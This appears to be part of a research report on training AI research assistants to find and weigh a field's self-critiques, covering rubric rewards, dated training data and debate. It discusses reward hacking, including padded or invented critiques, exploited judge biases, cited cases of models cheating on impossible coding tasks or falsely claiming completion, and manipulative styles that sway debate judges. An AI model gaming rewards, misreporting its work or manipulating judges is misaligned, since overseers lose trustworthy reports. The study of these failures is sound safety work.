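Even a 3.2% error rate adds up over many comparisons. Suppose the report never mentions the failed replication, and the judge compares that self-critique with 20 of the report's passages. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly matches at least one passage is 1 − 0.968²⁰, or about 48%. The real figure should be lower, because most of the passages will be about something obviously different. Still, a person should confirm each reported match, which takes much less time than reading the whole report.

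It is harder to judge whether a critique is current and whether it ignores existing replies, because both depend on what has happened in the field since 2023. The judge should use the experts' dated list rather than its memory. The experts should check whether an objection is new, because that requires another search, which can miss the same forum posts that the assistant missed.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments. Before relying on any judge, a developer can test it on the scorecard's task by planting faults in reports that experts have already graded. For checker training, the developer could delete the sentence about the founders' 2025 post, change "failed to repeat" to "disproved", or remove a reply. A judge that gives the altered report the same grades as the original isn't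 ready to replace a person.

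## Training the assistant to look for self-criticism first

When the assistant wrote the officer's first report, nothing made it check whether the founders had changed their minds. A developer could require that check by making the assistant submit a list of the field's self-critiques before writing a verdict. For checker training, the procedure might run as follows.

1. *Search without judging.* The assistant follows the search steps for an unfamiliar field and does not state a leaning.
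2. *Hand in the list.* For each self-critique, it gives the author, the date, a link, a short quotation and the latest reply it found. If it found few, it hands in its queries as well.
3. *Check the list.* A separate program opens each link and confirms that the quotation is on the page.
4. *Read both sides together.* The assistant gets the full text of the critiques, the replies and the programme's best results, in shuffled order.
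5. *Write the verdict.* The assistant explains how each open critique affects its recommendation. It may add to the list at this stage but not delete from it.

The software should enforce this order, for instance by keeping the report-writing tool switched off until the list of self-critiques has passed the check. Even then, the assistant may already favor a verdict before its first query, for example if it learned in training that checker training was promising. The procedure can only stop it from writing that verdict into the report before the list passes.

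### Whether the order matters

The usual argument for listing critiques first is that an early verdict steers the later search. The best support comes from tests in which a user gave an agent a wrong answer. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion. The share of its searches that returned mostly documents for the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%.

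But an assistant that writes its verdict first is following its own guess, not a user's. When Xiao and Yu had agents state a hypothesis before searching, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.5. Only the 9.5-point gain, by GLM-5, could be distinguished from chance. A one-sentence guess about a fictional author may influence an agent less than a page of argument about a real programme, so this result doesn't refute the usual argument, but it leaves that argument with little direct support.

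The argument against the procedure is that critics who come first may anchor the verdict. Xiao and Yu gave agents a first page of results with one document for the right answer, one for the wrong answer and one neutral. Moving the wrong document to the top raised the share of trials in which agents adopted the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of the ten models. (The tenth had too many missing responses to tell.)

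When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten. They also didn't have to search in that condition, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can collect the critics first as long as it reads all the sources together before deciding, which is the purpose of step 4. Reading everything won't protect every model. Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document after seeing the wrong one listed first, but MiniMax M2.5 did so in 66% of such trials.

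Nobody seems to have compared critique-first and verdict-first assistants directly. An experiment could give one assistant a closed library on each of many research programmes, with the same number of tool calls in every condition:

- *Critiques first:* it lists the self-critiques, then writes the verdict.
- *Verdict first:* it writes the verdict, then lists the self-critiques, then revises the verdict.
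- *Defence first:* it lists the programme's best results and replies, then the self-critiques, then writes the verdict.

All three groups have to list self-critiques, so any difference between them comes from the order and not from the instruction to look. About half of the programmes should have critiques that researchers later answered. Otherwise, an order that only made the assistant judge programmes more harshly would look like an improvement.

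Thirty programmes would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in critique recall, but verdicts need more. Suppose that switching from defence first to critiques first turns a yes into a no for 15% of programmes and a no into a yes for 5%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting this, the number of programmes is:

n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.10²)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 154

### Instructions and imitation

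The easiest way to get an assistant to follow the procedure is to instruct it to. An instruction doesn't reward the model for following the procedure, so its effect depends on what the model already does well, and the wording matters. Xiao and Yu's instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 to 40 points in the four models that gained from it. In the same models, an instruction to open a source for each answer they had seen raised accuracy by only 1.5 to 21 points, probably because an agent can't open a source it never found. Instructions also reduced smoothing much more when the assistant was given the full documents.

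A developer can instead train the assistant to reproduce, step by step, good searches recorded from a stronger model. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, collected about 16,000 records of GPT-5 searching and answering questions, and trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Its average score on four benchmarks of long answers rose from 31.9 to 53.9. Training on just 5% of the records, or about 800, brought substantial gains on long answers.

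Imitation also passes on the teacher's omissions. Shao and colleagues discarded records of short questions if the final answer was wrong, but for long questions they checked only the format, so a record in which GPT-5 judged a field without finding a retraction would have stayed in. To teach the critique-first procedure, a developer would have the teacher follow it on fields whose self-critiques experts have listed, and keep only the records in which the teacher found most of the listed critiques.

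### Reinforcement learning with rubrics

In reinforcement learning with a rubric reward, the model writes several reports on the same question and an LLM judge grades each against a list of criteria. Training then makes the model more likely to write reports like the ones that scored above the group's average. In DR Tulu, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the reward is:

reward = sum of (weight × grade) ÷ sum of the positive weights

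Criteria with negative weights describe faults. This stage raised DR Tulu's average from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at the time (64.9).

Training worked better when the model that wrote the criteria could search first. In a shorter test, Shao and colleagues started from an average score of 54.7. Training with one general rubric for all questions raised it to 54.8, criteria that a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and criteria it wrote after a search raised it to 56.7. These differences are small, but they would probably be larger for a field's self-criticism. If a model wrote criteria for checker training from memory, they might reward reports for stating the 2023 prediction.

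DR Tulu's rubrics also evolve during training. At each step, the rubric writer reads the new reports and their searches. It adds positive criteria for useful content in some of the reports, and negative criteria for tricks such as copying sources word for word to get better citation scores. It then drops any added criterion on which every report gets the same grade, because that criterion can't separate good reports from bad. Evolving the rubrics raised the average score by up to two points.

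This method works poorly for obscure self-critiques. The rubric writer learns about new material mainly from the reports, so if none of them found the founders' 2025 post, it is unlikely to write a criterion for it. If it does write one, every report fails it and the criterion is dropped. The developer can put expert-listed self-critiques among the permanent criteria, which Shao and colleagues keep throughout training. But a criterion that every report fails still has no effect on training, because it doesn't change which reports score above average. If the model writes eight reports per question and each has a 5% chance of finding the post, all eight miss it 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Training the model to imitate good search records first would help by raising that 5%.

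People can write better criteria than models can, but they take longer. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. One question is whether social media has done more good than harm. A report gains 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and loses 4 for making sweeping statements about mental health without citations. The leading research agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved.

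*ResearchRubrics* is a test, so it doesn't show what training on such criteria would do. It took more than 2,800 hours to make, or about 28 hours per question. Its writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in each one. A rubric for checker training would need someone who had read the 2025 post.

### Rewarding traits and consistency

Some training rewards a general disposition instead of particular content. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to move Claude's answers closer to written traits. One trait reads, in part, "I try to understand and explain different perspectives with nuance". Another is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal.

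Anthropic has not published scores from before and after this training. Its high even-handedness scores come from models that also had instructions to be even-handed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the traits. Several of the traits would be wrong for the officer's assistant, because they discourage taking sides and the officer has asked for a verdict. A more suitable trait would be "Before I judge a field, I find out what its own members have criticised and whether anyone has answered those criticisms."

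In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of their method. They start from a list of 38 techniques that can slant an answer while it appears neutral. These include the straw man and "asymmetric skepticism", demanding strong proof from one side while accepting the other side's claims at face value.

The training uses two rewards on separate sets of questions. For the balance reward, a judge compares the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gives the highest score to an answer midway between them. The judge then multiplies that score by one for helpfulness, so an empty answer scores zero however balanced it is. The other reward favours direct, substantial help and penalises hedging. Each reward blocks an easy way to exploit the other, since a model could otherwise look balanced by saying very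 little, or helpful by agreeing with whatever the user wanted.

Training the open model Qwen3-14B on about 500 questions of each kind raised its tone consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its help consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best commercial model in the comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Training also raised Qwen3-14B's score from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's public test of even-handedness, which uses quite different prompts. When Phan and colleagues instead gave Claude Opus 4.7 only Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness, its tone score rose by 11.5 points but its help score fell by 11.9.

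These scores combine all 38 techniques, so they don't show how much the training reduced straw men or asymmetric scepticism. Aiming for the midpoint would be a mistake in research, where one side may have lost the argument. For checker training, a developer could keep the consistency goal and drop the midpoint. This would mean writing two versions of one study with the same design, one in which the checker keeps up and one in which it falls behind, and rewarding the assistant for raising the same doubts about both.

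### Training data from past dates

All of these methods need fields with a known list of self-critiques, and paying experts to compile one is expensive. A developer can get much of the list from the published record by freezing a library at a past date, asking the assistant for a verdict as of that date, and scoring the verdict against the self-critiques and replies that were already public.

For interpretability research, the date might be 31 January 2025. The list would then include Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 post, the replies below it and the author's later partial retraction, but not the negative results on sparse autoencoders from February and March 2025. If the developer moves the date to the end of 2025, the list also includes those results and the change of direction by Nanda's team. One field can therefore supply several training examples with different right answers, so the assistant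 can't do well by memorising one list.

For studying automated research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*: using research completed after a model's training cut-off, because the answers exist but the model hasn't seen them. They add that older, weaker models leave more completed research to choose from.

Date filters on ordinary search engines don't reliably keep out later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested them with forecasting questions whose answers came out after the chosen date. On Google, searches for 71% of questions returned at least one page with major later information, and searches for 41% returned at least one page that gave away the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The causes included updated pages, boxes of related articles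 and wrong dates. The study recommends using saved copies of the web with reliable timestamps.

Search rankings can reflect later events even when the library contains no later pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan", limited to pre-pandemic articles, whose results gave prominence to an institute of virology that became famous only later. A critique that turned out to be important might also rank higher today than it did when it was new. An assistant trained on such results could learn to expect self-critiques on the first page, where real ones usually don't appear. Keyword search or an older embedding model would avoid this problem.

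The assistant can also leak information it learned in training. A model trained on text about the 2025 results might mention them in a verdict dated January 2025. The simplest rule is to give no credit for anything that isn't in the frozen library. This kind of leak is hard to measure. A common check is whether a model scores better on events from before its training cut-off than on later ones. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), models failed such a check on questions whose answers they could not have seen, because the check also picks up differences due only to how recent the questions are.

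### A simple reward, and how to game it

A developer could score each dated verdict with three quantities:

reward = recall + faithfulness − bad share

The first two are critique recall and faithful attribution from the scorecard, and the bad share is the fraction of the report's critiques that are fabricated or irrelevant. A sound objection that isn't on the list carries no penalty, because penalizing it would teach the assistant never to say anything new.

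Suppose the list has ten self-critiques. One report makes 30 objections in a line each, and the other makes five and explains them well.

| | 30 shallow objections | 5 well-stated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Listed self-critiques named | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Stated correctly | 2 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Fabricated or irrelevant | 18 of 30 | 0 of 5 |
| Reward for recall alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reward with all three parts | 0.80 + 0.25 − 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.50 + 1.00 − 0 = 1.50 |

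Rewarding recall alone would push the assistant towards the long list, which tells the officer much less. OpenAI's researchers saw the same problem when they trained a model to find errors in code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick.

Adding the three parts together gives too high a score to a report that finds few self-critiques. A report with one correct self-critique and nothing else scores 0.10 + 1.00 − 0 = 1.10, despite missing nine of the ten. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) suggests a better formula, an F₁ score that combines coverage of the rubric with precision, meaning that each part of the answer is necessary and factually correct. The F₁ score is low if either coverage or precision is low.

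The reward for the officer's assistant is 2 × *C* × *P* ÷ (*C* + *P*), where *C* is the share of listed self-critiques that the report states correctly and *P* is the share of the report's critiques that are neither fabricated nor irrelevant. The five well-stated critiques score 0.67, the 30 shallow ones 0.27 and the single critique 0.18.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied medical and science rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something and only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults. They trained a model on the medical questions with an accurate judge, then had three stronger models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. On seven-point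 scales, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

The assistant might learn to name a self-critique without explaining it, as in "Some have questioned replication." Judges often accept this. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all their runs, about a third of the false credits were for criteria with several requirements when the answer met only some of them, and a fifth were for answers that were merely on the right topic.

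A criterion such as "states the failed replication, its date and the lack of a reply" would make the same mistake likely. It is safer to make each part a separate criterion, and to give credit for the date and the lack of a reply only if the report states the critique correctly.

A model rewarded for finding critiques has an incentive to invent them when it finds none. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. An assistant required to find five self-critiques in a field that has only two is in a similar position. The developer should therefore set no minimum and include fields with little published self-criticism in the training data. For those fields, an answer such as "I found two, and here are my queries" should earn full marks. A frozen library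 also makes invented critiques easy to catch, because software can check whether it contains each quotation.

**Deference to insiders.** An assistant that is rewarded for finding insiders' criticism may come to treat insiders as right, and so may its judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites studies in which LLM judges gave more credit to a text labelled as an expert's, and in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the instructions warned against them. A whole field can also be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. A developer could show the assistant the same objection twice, once under a founder's name and once under an outsider's, and reward it for giving both the same weight.

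If the judge, like the assistant, doesn't know about the 2025 post, it may reward a verdict that ignores it. A better judge helps, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs the strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, about a seventh as often. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge known biases and watch when the model in training starts to exploit them. A developer could do this with a judge that favours famous critics, for example, to learn the warning signs.

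Two other remedies change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. It also describes another method, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on exactly the same list twice. Neither remedy would add a self-critique that nobody had listed, so people who know the field still have to check a sample of the grades.

### Debate as a training signal

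Debate might solve part of the problem by giving the assistant a reason to look for what a report left out. Two copies of the assistant would argue for and against funding checker training, and a judge would pick a winner to reward. The copy arguing for the grant would benefit from finding the 2025 post and pointing out that the 2023 prediction is out of date.

The method works only if judges respond to evidence more than to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style, for example by returning to its opening facts to anchor the judge, adding length or jargon, or using fallacies such as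 the straw man. The evidence in the story stayed the same.

Manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied it equally to true and false accusations. If the better-supported side normally won 60% of debates, it would win about 51% after a shift of that size against it. The four styles of manipulation had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was large enough on its own to rule out chance.

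The study may overstate the danger. All the debates came from four stories, and Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six LLM judges. But training would also favor whatever works, and the model would have far more attempts. The debaters also couldn't bring in outside evidence, so the experiment did not test the main reason debate appeals to the officer, which is that an opponent might find a missing document.

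That suggests rewarding debaters for what they find instead of for winning. Each copy would earn a reward for every relevant self-critique or reply that the other had missed, once a program confirmed that the document was in the frozen library. A judge would still have to decide what is relevant, but that is a narrower question than who won, and a persuasive style should have less influence on the answer.

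### When the errors are correlated

Debate breaks a claim into steps that a judge can check one at a time, but a verdict on a large body of research combines many uncertain findings. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this exposes a further problem with debate, because current methods don't deal satisfactorily with findings that may all be wrong for the same reason. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, helped to propose debate in 2018, so an assistant that judged debate from the 2018 proposal alone would miss this self-critique.

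Suppose ten results support checker training and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, such as that planted mistakes resemble real ones, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%. Even if a debater defended each result honestly, the verdict would still be far too confident.

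Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that assess whether the next, more capable AI is safe. They expect errors in this research to be harder to see than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produce more work than people can check. Because they share training data and often the same underlying model, they tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than an experiment, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a grant decision.

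At least two of the points still apply. The officer would probably have approved of the first report because every quotation in it was accurate, so training on the officer's approval would have rewarded the omission. If the officer asks three assistants trained against the same judge, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

Dated training data helps with the first problem, because the score depends on what researchers had published and not on whether a reader was satisfied. It works best for listing self-critiques, which can be checked against the published record. There is no similar record for checking how the assistant weighs them, so a developer who trains only on listing is relying on the skill to carry over to weighing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm this without some way of judging the harder task. They suggest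 starting with tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. For the officer, a verdict on checker training is such a task.

To show which evidence is correlated, the assistant could add a column to its list for the assumption behind each result and critique. If seven of the ten results depend on planted mistakes, the officer would know to ask the founders about that first.
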